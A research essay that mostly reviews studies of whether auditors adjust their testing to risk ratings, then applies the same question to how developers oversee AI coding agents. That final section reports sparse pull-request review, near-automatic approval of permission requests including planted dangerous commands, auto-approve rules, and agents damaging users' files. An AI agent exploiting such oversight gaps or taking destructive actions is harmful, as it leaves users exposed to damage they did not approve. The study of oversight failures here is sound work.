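None of the questions about regret helped to explain the results, but this doesn't rule regret out. Bonner and Majors wanted the questions to separate worry about wrongly changing a rating from worry about wrongly keeping one. Instead, the auditors' answers separated worry about going over budget from worry about missing a misstatement.

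A fourth possibility is that auditors feel less responsible for work they didn't create. NC State (2025) describes an experiment by Li, Gold, Brazel and Leiby on data analytic tests, which auditors run on a client's data and often take over from a colleague. The researchers worried that auditors would feel less ownership of an inherited test, and so do less when it turned up a warning sign of fraud. The same could apply to last year's risk ratings, which are also often someone else's work.

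### What the instruction changed

In the 2018 experiment, Bonner and colleagues tried two reminders to counter the effect of filled-in forms, but neither worked. One warned auditors that they could not rely only on what they knew from prior audits and urged them to be skeptical. The other was similar but included an example from the task.

The later instruction worked better than the reminders, raising the number of changed risks that auditors got right on filled-in forms from 7.39 to 9.26 (p = 0.006). Unlike the reminders, it explained what the firm wanted and why. It also made the task easier, because auditors no longer had to worry about the exact rating. The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered, since every auditor who received the instruction received all of it.

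With the instruction, the gap between the two kinds of form fell from 2.43 risks to 0.85, and the 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap is about −0.6 to 2.3. Bonner and Majors conclude that the instruction completely removed the harm from filled-in forms. That may be right, but the true gap could also be almost as large as it was without the instruction.

It is also uncertain whether the instruction helped auditors with filled-in forms more than those with blank ones. Bonner and Majors tested that difference (the interaction) with a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the direction they predicted, and the result was marginal (p = 0.063). A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.13.

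The instruction probably didn't work just by revealing how the researchers would score the auditors. It asked for the right direction, which is what the score counted, but auditors with blank forms received the same hint and hardly improved on the changed risks. A bigger practical problem is that a team can't plan its sample from the direction alone. It needs to know whether a risk has gone from 2 to 3 or from 2 to 5.

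The instruction didn't make auditors change ratings indiscriminately. On unchanged risks, auditors with filled-in forms were about as accurate with it as without it, and those with blank forms were more accurate with it. This makes it more attractive than asking auditors whether they want to reconsider each rating, which Bonner and Majors thought might lead to too many changes.

### Ratings that don't move

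The auditors in these experiments rated risks but did not plan any tests. Still, the results support what the Dutch study of eight clients suggested, that a plan can stay the same when risks change because the ratings made before planning don't reflect the change.

If auditors correctly record 53% of changes in risk, as they did on filled-in forms, and adjust their tests for half of the changes they record, only about 26% of all changes in risk would affect the testing. A comparison of ratings with tests would still show a response to half of the recorded changes.

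Unrecorded changes may also help explain why ratings seldom changed in the PCAOB data on large American firms, although the risks of many of the firms' clients may have been stable.

The experiments are a limited guide to real audits because the participants were junior and worked without the senior colleague who would normally review their ratings. That colleague might know the client well enough to notice a missed change, or might have an even stronger habit of keeping things the same as last year. Bonner and Majors raise the second possibility but did not test senior auditors. They also told participants that the firm had chosen the form because it struck the right balance between effectiveness and efficiency, which may have made the old ratings seem more official than they would in practice.

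### Adding tests is easier than cutting them

When auditors do notice a change in risk, they seem to respond more readily to increases than to decreases. Joyce and Biddle (1981), in *Anchoring and adjustment in probabilistic inference in auditing*, ran experiments on whether auditors anchor on an initial figure. Wright and Mock report that auditors in these experiments planned substantially larger samples when the client's controls got weaker, but were reluctant to plan smaller ones when controls got stronger.

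The response to weaker controls was therefore the opposite of what anchoring would predict. *The Impact of Conservatism, Internal Control Reliability, and Experience* (Cohen, 1987) describes it as an overadjustment. Caution explains both why auditors keep a sample of 60 after controls improve and why they raise a sample too far after controls deteriorate, whereas anchoring can explain only the first.

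Mock and Turner (1981) did find anchoring when they asked auditors to choose sample sizes for four tests of the revenue cycle, according to Wright and Mock. The auditors planned larger samples when controls deteriorated, but their choices depended significantly on the sample size in the initial plan. So auditors may respond to risk in the right direction and still stay too close to last year's sample size.

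Cohen found a similar reluctance to cut testing in an experiment with 50 seniors and 46 managers from eight national firms. The auditors received a sample audit plan for sales and collections, a description of the client's controls, and the results of analytical procedures. They added hours when the results suggested a problem, but were reluctant to remove hours when they looked fine.

Experience did not make a significant difference overall, but seniors and managers seemed to reach their decisions differently. Seniors made similar changes in every version of the case except the one with strong controls and no sign of a problem, where they appeared to hold back. Managers made similar changes in every version except the one with weak controls and signs of a problem, the only one where they appeared to add much.

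This one-sided caution could eventually produce an audit program that stays the same when risk changes. For an account with inherent risk at the maximum of 1.0 and control risk of 0.5, the earlier sampling formula gives 46 items. If the controls fail, control risk rises to 1.0 and the team properly increases the sample to 60. If the controls then recover but the team won't cut the sample, it stays at 60. The next time the controls fail, the team has no reason to add items because it already tests 60. A researcher who began observing after the first failure would see control risk rise and fall while the sample never changed.

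This caution is partly reasonable. Controls that were weak last year have a short record of working, so a careful auditor might not trust them immediately. An extra test also takes only a few hours, while a missed misstatement can lead to a lawsuit. But the audit risk model already accounts for the seriousness of a missed misstatement through a low acceptable audit risk. Once the team has good evidence that the controls work, the model gives the same sample size whether they were weak or strong last year.

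Total audit hours fell between the late 1980s and 2002, so auditors must have removed tests as well as added them. Some of the cuts may come from pressure on fees rather than from lower risk. If firms add tests in response to risk but remove them to meet budgets, the link between risk and testing would weaken even though the additions were sensible.

### What the partner wants

Auditors don't usually describe cost as their main concern. Wright and Mock asked experienced auditors to compare the considerations behind an audit plan, and the auditors ranked the quality of the evidence first, the amount of evidence second and cost a distant third. But they were giving their own views, and on a real audit they would also have to satisfy a partner.

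In *The Effect of Partner Preferences on the Development of Risk-Adjusted Program Plans*, Bierstaker and Wright (2005) gave 61 auditors a case in which risks had risen since the previous year and asked them to plan the tests for the revenue cycle. Some learned that the partner preferred efficiency, and others that the partner wanted a balance between efficiency and effectiveness.

The auditors whose partner wanted efficiency recognized that risk had risen but did not change their plans to match. Those whose partner wanted a balance between effectiveness and efficiency planned more tests and more hours. Luo describes the second partner as preferring effectiveness, but that partner also cared about efficiency. Apparently, auditors responded to the higher risk as long as their partner didn't put efficiency first.

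A failure to understand risk doesn't easily explain this, because the auditors with the efficiency-minded partner had seen the increase. A better form could help a team record that risk has risen, but the team might still not change its tests if it thinks the partner wants a short audit.

Auditors whose partner wanted a balance also rated the risks higher, even though the case was the same. This is a problem for studies of real audit files. Suppose one partner pushes for efficiency and another for balance, and their clients are equally risky. The first partner's files will contain lower risk ratings and fewer tests than the second's. A researcher comparing the files would conclude that auditors adjust their testing to risk, when the partners' preferences explain the differences in both ratings and testing.

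The evidence on partners is mixed. In another experiment, which varied both the partner's preference and the pressure to keep fees down, the preference had no significant effect on auditors' judgments, but fee pressure affected the hours they budgeted. Auditors may respond more to an actual cost constraint than to a partner's stated wishes, or the preference in that experiment may have been too weak to matter.

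A change of partner can also change the plan. *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Planning and Pricing*, which uses internal data from one large firm, reports that planned effort increases after a new partner takes over. New partners may be more willing to question a plan they did not approve, but they also have to learn about the client, so the extra effort may have little to do with risk. It would be more informative to know whether the planned tests follow the client's risks more closely after the change.

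### Standard audit programs

Many audit teams start with a standard program, either from their own firm or from an outside publisher. Firms have good reason to use one, because without it the tests a client gets may depend heavily on who plans them. In the experiments that Wright and Mock reviewed, auditors with the same case often chose very different amounts of testing, and Wright and Mock's own participants also divided audit time differently.

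Standard documents also help a firm control the quality of its work, and Bonner and Majors note that the PCAOB regards them as an important resource. But teams may complete the standard program without ever adapting it. In Asare and Wright's fraud case, auditors without a standard program designed more effective tests.

The AICPA has found this problem through its peer review program, in which outside accountants check a firm's audit work. *Taking the risk out of risk assessment* (2018), an article by AICPA staff in the Journal of Accountancy, reports that in 2016 more than one in ten firms failed to comply with the American standards on assessing risks or responding to them. It describes many cases in which auditors assessed the risks because they had to, then ignored them when choosing tests.

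That is direct evidence that some auditors separate the two tasks, but the figure counts firms, so it doesn't show how many audits had the problem. It also doesn't show how many of the failures came from ignoring risks rather than never assessing them.

The AICPA staff also warn against repeating the same tests for clients in the same industry. If the concern at one manufacturer is theft of stock, auditors using a standard random sample could spend hours counting items that nobody would steal.

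Nearly every audit has at least one significant risk, meaning one that calls for special attention, according to the same article. A firm that never modifies its standard program is therefore probably breaking the standards. A reviewer can look for an unmodified program in a file that lists a significant risk, without having to judge whether the risk ratings are accurate. This check would catch the most obvious cases, although a team could pass it by adding a token test.

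### Inspections of risk assessment

PCAOB inspectors have found problems more often, though their figures measure something different. Strategic Finance, a magazine for accountants, reports that in 2012 inspectors examined 632 audits to which the risk assessment standards applied. In 26% of them, they found a failure related to those standards that contributed to the auditor issuing an opinion without enough support. The rate was 27% for 848 audits inspected in 2013, and preliminary results for 2014 were similar.

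Those rates are old, but the problem seems to persist. The PCAOB made risk assessment a priority for its inspections in 2023, and Bonner and Majors wrote in May 2025 that PCAOB data suggested a recent increase in deficiencies. Inspectors may have found more because they were looking harder, so audits didn't necessarily get worse.

The 26% and 27% also don't apply to all audits, because the PCAOB tends to select riskier clients for inspection. They cover several kinds of failure, such as missing a risk, or identifying it and doing too little about it. Only the second is a failure to match testing to the risk rating.

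Inspections are also likely to miss some of the stickiness. Bonner and Majors point out that inspectors can easily tell when a team has overlooked a well-known problem, such as a change in the economy. But they might have to redo most of the risk assessment to discover that a team missed something specific to one client, and they don't have time. Inspectors also concentrate on audits with too little testing, so they have little reason to object when a team wastes the client's money by testing a safe account heavily every year.

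### Testing what inspectors will check

Inspections can also shift testing away from riskier accounts. In *The Impact of Account-Level Inspection Risk on Audit Program Planning Decisions*, Detzen, Gold and Wright (2024) asked 182 experienced auditors to divide audit hours among a client's accounts. The researchers varied whether inspectors were likely to look at a particular account, but not the risk that the account was wrong.

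Auditors planned more hours for the account when they expected an inspection. They took the hours from other accounts, even ones with a high risk of misstatement. The American Accounting Association's summary puts the increase at about 7 hours for trade receivables. The summary doesn't give the total hours the auditors had to divide, so it's unclear whether that is a large increase.

These auditors were responding to the risk that an inspector would criticize them, which may feel more immediate than the risk of a misstatement that might never be discovered. Auditors can put their best work where they expect inspectors to look, just as a dishonest manager can keep a fraud away from the warehouses that auditors visit.

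If auditors expect inspectors to look at the same accounts every year and at every client, this pressure would also tend to make audit programs alike. Teams would test receivables heavily at both safe and risky manufacturers, and would keep doing so after the risk changed. That might explain some of the similarity among audit programs in Mock and Wright's 1999 sample of manufacturers, but not all of it, because the PCAOB did not yet exist.

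When inspectors choose accounts that really are risky, their pressure should push testing in the right direction, and the Finnish study offers some fragile evidence of this. But even well-chosen inspections may benefit high-risk clients disproportionately and unintentionally harm low-risk ones, a possibility Bhaskar (2019) examines in *How do Risk-Based Inspections Impact Auditor Behavior?*. Bhaskar had participants decide how much effort to put into a riskier and a safer client over 20 rounds, with or without the chance of an inspection.

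The American Accounting Association suggests that regulators could make more of their inspections random. Auditors would then have less reason to guess which accounts inspectors will choose, and more reason to base their testing on the risk of misstatement. But inspectors would spend more of their time on accounts that were unlikely to be wrong. A regulator could limit this by choosing most accounts for their risk and a few at random, as long as auditors couldn't tell in advance which accounts would not be inspected.

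## Whether auditors' risk ratings are good enough to act on

Partners, inspectors and last year's forms can all keep auditors from matching their testing to risk. But ignoring the risk ratings is a mistake only if they contain useful information. If they don't, moving hours toward accounts rated high-risk takes work away from accounts that are just as likely to be misstated.

### How good a rating has to be

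In this invented example, a team has 40 hours to split between two accounts, and a material error in either would be equally serious. If an account contains an error and the team spends *h* hours on it, the chance of missing the error is e^(−h/10). Each extra hour cuts the remaining chance of a miss by about a tenth.

The team will miss the fewest errors if one more hour would do as much good in either account. If the accounts have error probabilities p₁ and p₂, that happens when p₁ × e^(−h₁/10) = p₂ × e^(−h₂/10), which gives:

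**h₁ − h₂ = 10 × ln(p₁ ÷ p₂)**

With probabilities of 20% and 5%, the best split gives the riskier account 26.9 hours and the other 13.1, a difference of 10 × ln 4, or 13.9 hours. Equal hours would lead to 0.0338 expected misses, or about 34 for every 1,000 such pairs of accounts. The best split lowers this by a fifth, to 0.0271.

If the ratings carry no information and each account has a 12.5% chance of error, the same 26.9 and 13.1 hours lead to 0.0423 expected misses, a quarter more than equal hours would. The table also shows results for a twofold difference in risk and for a more cautious split of the hours.

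| True chance of error | Expected misses, 20 and 20 hours | Expected misses, 23.5 and 16.5 hours | Expected misses, 26.9 and 13.1 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 5% | 0.0338 | 0.0287 | 0.0271 |
| 16.7% and 8.3% | 0.0338 | 0.0319 | 0.0338 |
| 12.5% and 12.5% | 0.0338 | 0.0359 | 0.0423 |

A team that acts on a fourfold difference in risk neither gains nor loses if the true difference is twofold. The cautious split is much safer because it does about a quarter of the harm when the ratings are worthless, and it still gives about three-quarters of the benefit when they are right.

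Doubts about the ratings usually justify changing testing less in response to them, but not ignoring them. If the ratings are rough, some of the weak responses in audit files could be about right.

The formula also depends on how much riskier one account is than the other, and auditors may not measure risk that way. Shailer, Wade and colleagues asked senior auditors at large firms in Sydney, Kuala Lumpur and Auckland how they assess inherent risk. Their assessments were mostly qualitative, and a third of the auditors judged inherent and control risk together.

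### Ratings and the errors auditors found

Waller (1993) compared auditors' risk ratings with the errors found in the same audits. Luo summarizes the result as a low association between inherent risk ratings and errors, and no significant association for control risk. That summary is accurate but incomplete, and the details are more favorable to the auditors.

The study used about 5,000 ratings from 215 KPMG Peat Marwick audits, covering receivables, inventory and money clients owed suppliers. The firm had its auditors rate both risks for each assertion, which is a claim the client makes about an account, such as that the recorded debts exist or that all debts have been recorded. The files also showed whether the auditors had found an error larger than the tolerable amount.

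Error rates differed significantly between the assertions within an account, but auditors typically rated all of an account's assertions the same. Across all assertions, those with higher inherent risk ratings had slightly more errors, after allowing for control risk and detection risk. The link was considerably stronger for the most important assertion in each account.

Auditors seem to have thought carefully about one assertion and filled in the rest mechanically. If so, a team has good reason to give little weight to most of its ratings, but not to ignore the careful one. Auditors mostly rated control risk at the maximum, probably to avoid testing controls, and with so little variation in the ratings, any link with errors would be hard to detect.

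Good ratings can also have a low correlation with errors because most accounts don't contain a material error. Suppose half of all accounts have a 20% chance of error, the other half have a 5% chance, and auditors rate every account correctly. The correlation between ratings and errors would be only 0.23, but acting on those ratings would prevent a fifth of the misses in the illustration. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence that ratings are useless. It would be more helpful to know how much higher the error rate is among accounts rated high than among those rated low.

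### Facts about the client

Other researchers have looked for client characteristics associated with errors, and Caster, Massey and Wright (2000) review this work in *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors*. In one of the larger studies, Kreutzfeldt and Wallace (1986) examined 1,506 errors from 260 Arthur Andersen audits. Auditors found more and larger errors at clients with weak management controls, low profits or little ready cash. Conditions outside the company had little association with errors.

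Houghton and Fogarty (1991) studied 2,272 errors from 480 audits by another large firm, Deloitte Haskins & Sells. About 64% of the errors came from transactions that the client did not process systematically. Auditors could have predicted another 10% from what they knew about the client's industry, its business and its past errors. An audit team might therefore do better to identify the transactions outside the client's normal routine than to rate the whole account.

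Evidence on auditors' ratings of controls is mixed. Wright and Wright (1996) examined 368 corrections from 186 audits in *The relationship between assessment of internal control strength and error occurrence, impact and cause*. Where auditors rated controls as weaker, corrections were more frequent and more likely to affect income, but not larger. Routine errors also made up a larger share of the total, which supports the usual response of testing more items when controls are weak.

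Johnson (1987), in *Auditor Detected Errors and Related Client Traits*, analyzed 647 errors from two years of British audits. The size and direction of errors were related to clients' return on assets and the pressure on them to meet budgets, but rarely to measures of control risk. According to Caster and co-authors, Johnson thought this might be because the measure of controls was broad and nearly all the clients were public companies, which may have had at least adequate controls.

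A more recent study is more favorable to the audit risk model. Ruhnke and Schmidt (2014), in *Misstatements in Financial Statements*, found that audit corrections at a Big 4 firm in Germany varied systematically with inherent and control risk factors, as the model predicts.

These studies show that some information about a client helps to predict errors, but not all of them show that auditors use that information in their ratings. Backof, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Can combining judgment decomposition and notetaking improve group auditors' sensitivity*, write that auditors have historically overlooked qualitative risks, and that earlier attempts to improve their response to those risks failed. A team could therefore have good reason to distrust a rating but still to act on the facts in its file.

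### More testing finds more errors

All of these studies count only the errors that auditors found, so they leave out any that auditors missed. Caster and colleagues describe the danger as a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a team rates an account as risky, tests it more, and so finds more errors.

The illustration shows roughly how large this bias could be. If two accounts each have a 12.5% chance of error, and the team spends 26.9 hours on the one it rated riskier and 13.1 on the other, it will find an error 11.7% of the time in the first and 9.1% of the time in the second. A researcher would see more errors where the rating was higher and conclude that the ratings had some predictive value, even though they had none.

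However, the amount of testing can explain why high ratings go with errors only if auditors test more where their ratings are high. If testing follows risk only weakly, this bias should be modest.

The tests themselves may distort the evidence more. In studies of confirmation letters, researchers planted errors in customers' balances to see who would report them. Customers were more likely to object when the error overstated their debt than when it understated it. In a 1990 study by Caster, customers reported only 47% of the planted errors. Several studies of audit files found that errors in receivables mostly overstate the balance, but this may be partly because customers are more likely to report overstatements.

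The comparison between safe and risky clients is still fair if the tests miss the same share of errors at both. But if the tests are worse at finding the kinds of errors that risky clients make, the comparison would make good ratings look poor.

The methods that catch errors also differ from study to study. *Auditor Detected Misstatements and the Effect of Information Technology* (Austen, Eilifsen and Messier, 2003) covers 58 Norwegian audits from 1997. Auditors first found 62% of the errors through detailed checks of documents, calculations and account balances, compared with 48% in an earlier study of audits from 1984 and 1985. They first found 29% by asking the client's staff, comparing figures with expectations and remembering last year's errors, down from 50%. Both the errors and the auditors' habits may have changed, which is one reason error counts from different decades are hard to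 combine. Austen and co-authors caution that the errors auditors miss may differ from the ones they find.

### Arguments for a stable program

Even if the ratings have some value, one reason to keep an audit program much as it was is that most companies don't change much in a year. *Some empirical evidence on the stability of accounting error characteristics over time* (Ham, Losell and Smieliauskas, 1987) found that total errors were fairly stable but their sources were not. This is a decent reason to keep total hours about the same but a poor one to repeat the same tests, since a client with a steady number of errors may have most of them in inventory one year and in unpaid bills the next.

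Defenders of uniform testing also have a better argument because the sources of error are unstable. If auditors can't predict where errors will move, they should spread their work fairly evenly. Whether they can predict this again depends on how good their ratings are.

The minimum testing that auditing standards require is another defense. *ISA (UK and Ireland) 330 The auditor's responses to assessed risks*, from the FRC, Britain's audit regulator, requires it because risk assessment is a matter of judgment and may miss some risks. This reasoning is sound, because a team that spent all 40 hours on the account with the 20% risk would miss only a few errors there but every error in the other account. Its expected misses would be 0.0537, well above the 0.0338 from splitting the hours equally.

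But a minimum is a reason to do some work on every account, not the same amount. Even if the team had to spend at least 10 hours on each account, it could still choose 26.9 and 13.1 hours. The formula already protects the safer account somewhat, because the first few hours there are more useful than the last few on the riskier one.

Another reason to repeat tests is that auditors can compare the results from year to year. If a team writes to 60 customers every year and the number of errors rises from two to six, it has learned something about the client. If it had changed the test, it couldn't easily tell whether the client or the test caused the rise. A standard program also makes it easier for a firm to supervise junior staff and defend its work.

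A firm can keep most of these benefits by repeating a core of tests and varying the rest. If it repeats every test, it will tend to miss the same errors each year. For example, customers who don't report that their debts were recorded as too small this year probably won't report it next year either, so a clean record may partly reflect a weak test. Caster and co-authors similarly say that standard programs may catch a wide variety of common errors but make it harder for auditors to add tests for unusual errors or fraud.

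Finally, the written rating may not be what the team used to plan its tests. The Journal of Accountancy's *Audit smarter by reassessing audit risk* reports that partners frequently approve risk assessment forms well after the client's year-end, when much of the planning is over. The team may have responded to risks it discussed in a meeting and filled in the form later, so the tests would bear little relation to the rating. That would do more to justify the testing than the paperwork, and it wouldn't justify the testing of a team that never discussed the risks.

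### Telling caution from inertia

A reader of the audit file can't tell from an unchanged program whether the team distrusted its risk ratings or never thought about them. Caster and co-authors propose getting better data on errors by planting errors in accounts and by auditing every transaction in an account that has already had a normal audit.

Researchers can plant errors to measure how well a test works, but not to check whether auditors' ratings are right, because the researchers decide where the errors go. A complete second audit can check both the test and the ratings if researchers pick accounts at random from each rating level. Otherwise they would probably concentrate on accounts that already looked suspicious.

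Such a study would be expensive but wouldn't need a huge sample. If the true error rates are 20% for high ratings and 5% for low ones, researchers would need about 75 accounts at each level for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 16.7% and 8.3%, they would need about 250 at each level. A firm could reduce the cost by adding a fixed amount of extra testing to randomly chosen accounts instead of redoing the whole audit, but it would then miss some errors.

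Equal testing would be hard to defend if accounts with high ratings were four times as likely as other accounts to contain errors, but if they were only slightly more likely to, the teams that kept their hours nearly equal would have been right, whatever their reasons.

Researchers could study why auditors barely adjust their testing to their risk ratings by telling some auditors how often the firm's past ratings had been right and telling others nothing. Auditors who had held back because they distrusted the ratings should shift more hours toward the areas rated risky if they learn that the ratings are reliable, and fewer if they learn that they aren't. Auditors who were just repeating last year's plan would do much the same in either case.

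Firms could also compare when teams settled their ratings with when they settled their tests, and check whether teams drop tests that never find anything, since distrust of the ratings wouldn't justify keeping an ineffective test. According to Caster and co-authors, Wright (1988) found that auditors tended to continue even ineffective tests but appeared to adapt their programs when risks changed.

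## How people check the work of AI agents

Developers who supervise AI coding agents can skip checking more easily than auditors can. An auditor who reuses last year's audit program still carries out its tests, but an agent's work often goes ahead after a single click. An agent's code usually arrives as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a developer can review before merging them into the project. Many agents also ask permission before actions such as deleting a file or running a command.

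Nobody seems to have compared the time reviewers spend on agent-written changes with risk ratings made beforehand, as researchers did with audit files. The evidence instead comes from surveys, comments in public projects, and data on permission requests.

### What developers say they do

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Half required extra human review for high-risk changes. Only 7% reviewed pull requests with a lot of AI-written code in roughly the same way as other pull requests, and 57% looked more closely at whether such changes were needlessly large or complex.

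These answers suggest that many developers mean to match their checking to risk. But 69% of those who answered the question agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents' code, and only 20% logged or audited what agents did. The respondents were volunteers from social media and a paid survey panel, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

The survey also asked how often developers approve seven types of agent action without close review. Depending on the type, 21% to 36% of respondents often did so. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files and highest for using the internet and connected tools, so developers do seem to review riskier actions a little more closely. Overall, 64% often approved at least one type without close review.

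Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful when approving actions. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That gap could easily be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a substantial difference (the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 0.41 to 1.42). Developers who inspected diffs, which show changes to the code, were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without close review.

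How much freedom developers gave their agents depended far more on the developer than on the type of work. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in autonomy ratings, while differences between 11 activities, such as testing, planning and security work, accounted for 2.1%. The equivalent in auditing would be for the amount of testing to depend mainly on the partner and hardly at all on the account. But the type of activity is only a rough guide to risk, and some of the remaining 70% may reflect developers responding to risks in their own projects.

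Developers who knew about the risks didn't check more closely either. Among developers aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The link remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than other developers did for six of the seven types of action. Some of this may be because people who tick many boxes in one survey question tend to do the same in the next.

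In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners matched questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Of the practitioners, 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI-written ones. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change and 19.4% would block a human-written one. These differences are a response to who wrote the code, not to the risk of a particular change. A reviewer who demanded the same extra evidence for every AI-written change, from a spelling correction to a new payment system, would still not be adjusting their checks to risk.

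### Pull requests in public projects

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by AI agents, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

In projects with both kinds of pull request in the data, people took part in 30.1% of the agent-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones, which suggests that the low overall rate isn't due to neglect of AI-written code. Subtracting those projects from the total leaves 23,980 agent-written pull requests. About 74% of these had no recorded review, and only 10% involved a person. The low overall rate therefore comes mostly from projects with little review of any kind on record, some of which may have no second developer to review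 the code.

Duma and colleagues counted a pull request as unreviewed if it had no review comments, so they would have missed any maintainer who read the code and approved it without commenting. A comment also isn't always a check. In the projects with both kinds of pull request, about a quarter of human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI agent.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organizations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written pull requests, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors probably account for it. The rate was below 30% for "fleet operators," presumably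 people who run many agents at once. Review seems to suffer more when one person submits a great deal of code than when AI writes it.

People seem to examine AI-written code slightly more closely than human-written code, according to one widely cited result. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects and found 11.8% more rounds of comments when people reviewed AI-written code. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so the increase is about a fifth of a comment. People reviewed AI-written code in only 6,519 of the conversations.

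The count also includes the agent's own replies. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to create a separate pull request and then said it couldn't. Longer conversations may reflect trouble with the agent rather than closer scrutiny. Only 17.5% of reviews of AI-written code led to a related change without further back-and-forth, compared with 47.6% for human-written code. Zhong and colleagues studied only code that drew a comment, so the 11.8% doesn't rule out that a large amount of AI-written code went unread.

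None of these studies rated the risk of each change, and people may choose what to review for reasons other than risk. Among the 3,109 pull requests in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), projects merged 68% of those that only people reviewed and 45% of those that only AI agents reviewed. Human reviewers may have improved the changes, but maintainers may also have chosen to review changes they already wanted.

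### Permission requests

Developers say they are more careful with dangerous requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 76.6% said they took more care with requests to write files, delete them or gain extra privileges. But 20.6% approved requests by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time.

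Users of Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the requests, because most are harmless. If one request in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, but they may reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach.

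An experiment gives more direct evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one ordinary permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Ordinary users refuse about 3% of all requests, so the testers probably responded somewhat to danger at first. By the end of a long session, they refused dangerous commands at close to that 3% rate. This compares two different groups of people, but it suggests that the testers had come to approve commands at nearly the same rate whether or not they were dangerous.

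Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users fully auto-approved about 20% of sessions and experienced users gave the agent more freedom. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some may have watched the agent work instead of approving its actions in advance.

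### Stated habits and actual behavior

About three-quarters of the practitioners in one survey said they checked dangerous requests more closely, but 86% of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved one. The two groups were different, and a person can check closely and still miss the danger, but the gap is a good reason not to assume that reviewers do what they say in surveys.

Auditors usually responded to risk more clearly in experiments, where changing a plan had no consequences for them, than in their files from real audits. Paid testers reviewing permission requests may instead respond less to risk in an artificial setting, because reading each command takes effort and they have little to lose if they approve a bad one on someone else's project. The 13.6% may therefore be too low for developers working on their own code.

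Reviewers can also say their habits haven't changed when they have. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 engineers as they reviewed code. All the code was written by people, but the researchers labeled some of it as AI-generated. Twenty of the 32 engineers said the label didn't change their criteria, yet participants generally spent longer looking at labeled code, up to 60% longer when it was more complex. They didn't scan it any more thoroughly, so the extra time doesn't necessarily mean a better review.

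Rahman and colleagues describe another experiment, by Singh and co-authors, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed code revisions. Labeling the revisions as AI-written had no clear effect. Developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, which is probably when careful review matters most. A reviewer could therefore spend more time on complex changes and still miss more errors.

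To learn whether developers check riskier work more carefully, researchers would need risk ratings made before each review, a record of how long the review took, and some measure of the errors the reviewer missed. They should also follow the same reviewers over time, because a developer might scrutinize dangerous requests in the first week and approve nearly everything by the tenth.

### Do the auditors' reasons apply?

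The nearest equivalent of last year's audit file is a saved permission. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that automatically approved some commands, and many of these rules allowed almost anything. A saved permission is harder to correct than an old rating on a filled-in audit form because the developer no longer sees the requests it approves. It also reduces checking, whereas reusing an old audit program keeps the old tests in place.

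Developers also reuse skills, which are sets of instructions for agents. According to research cited by Salerno and colleagues, developers commonly copy a skill and adapt its working steps but leave its limits on the agent's behavior largely unchanged. As a result, agents doing different work operate under much the same limits, whether those are strict or loose. An audit team does something similar when it fills in a new client's name on a standard audit program.

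Accountability mostly leads people to check more, and it makes auditors reluctant to cut tests. With agent-written code, it is often less clear who will answer for a mistake. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% named unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written pull request, compared with 14.6% for human-written ones. Pausing is cautious, but a busier reviewer might assume that somebody else is responsible. Reviewers who are accountable still need a way to decide which changes deserve the extra work.

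Time pressure strongly encourages people to check less. An audit budget limits the hours, but the number of accounts stays about the same from year to year. Agents can multiply the amount of code without giving reviewers more time to read it. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described having three hours to deliver something and deciding not to read any of the code, but to test it and ship it if it worked.

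Auditors may distrust their risk ratings, but developers who approve AI agents' actions often have no ratings at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. User approval played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request didn't make the effect clear. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes everything in the script. Developers who can't tell dangerous requests from safe ones have some reason to treat them alike, and when a session has hundreds of requests, approving them all is much easier than investigating each one.

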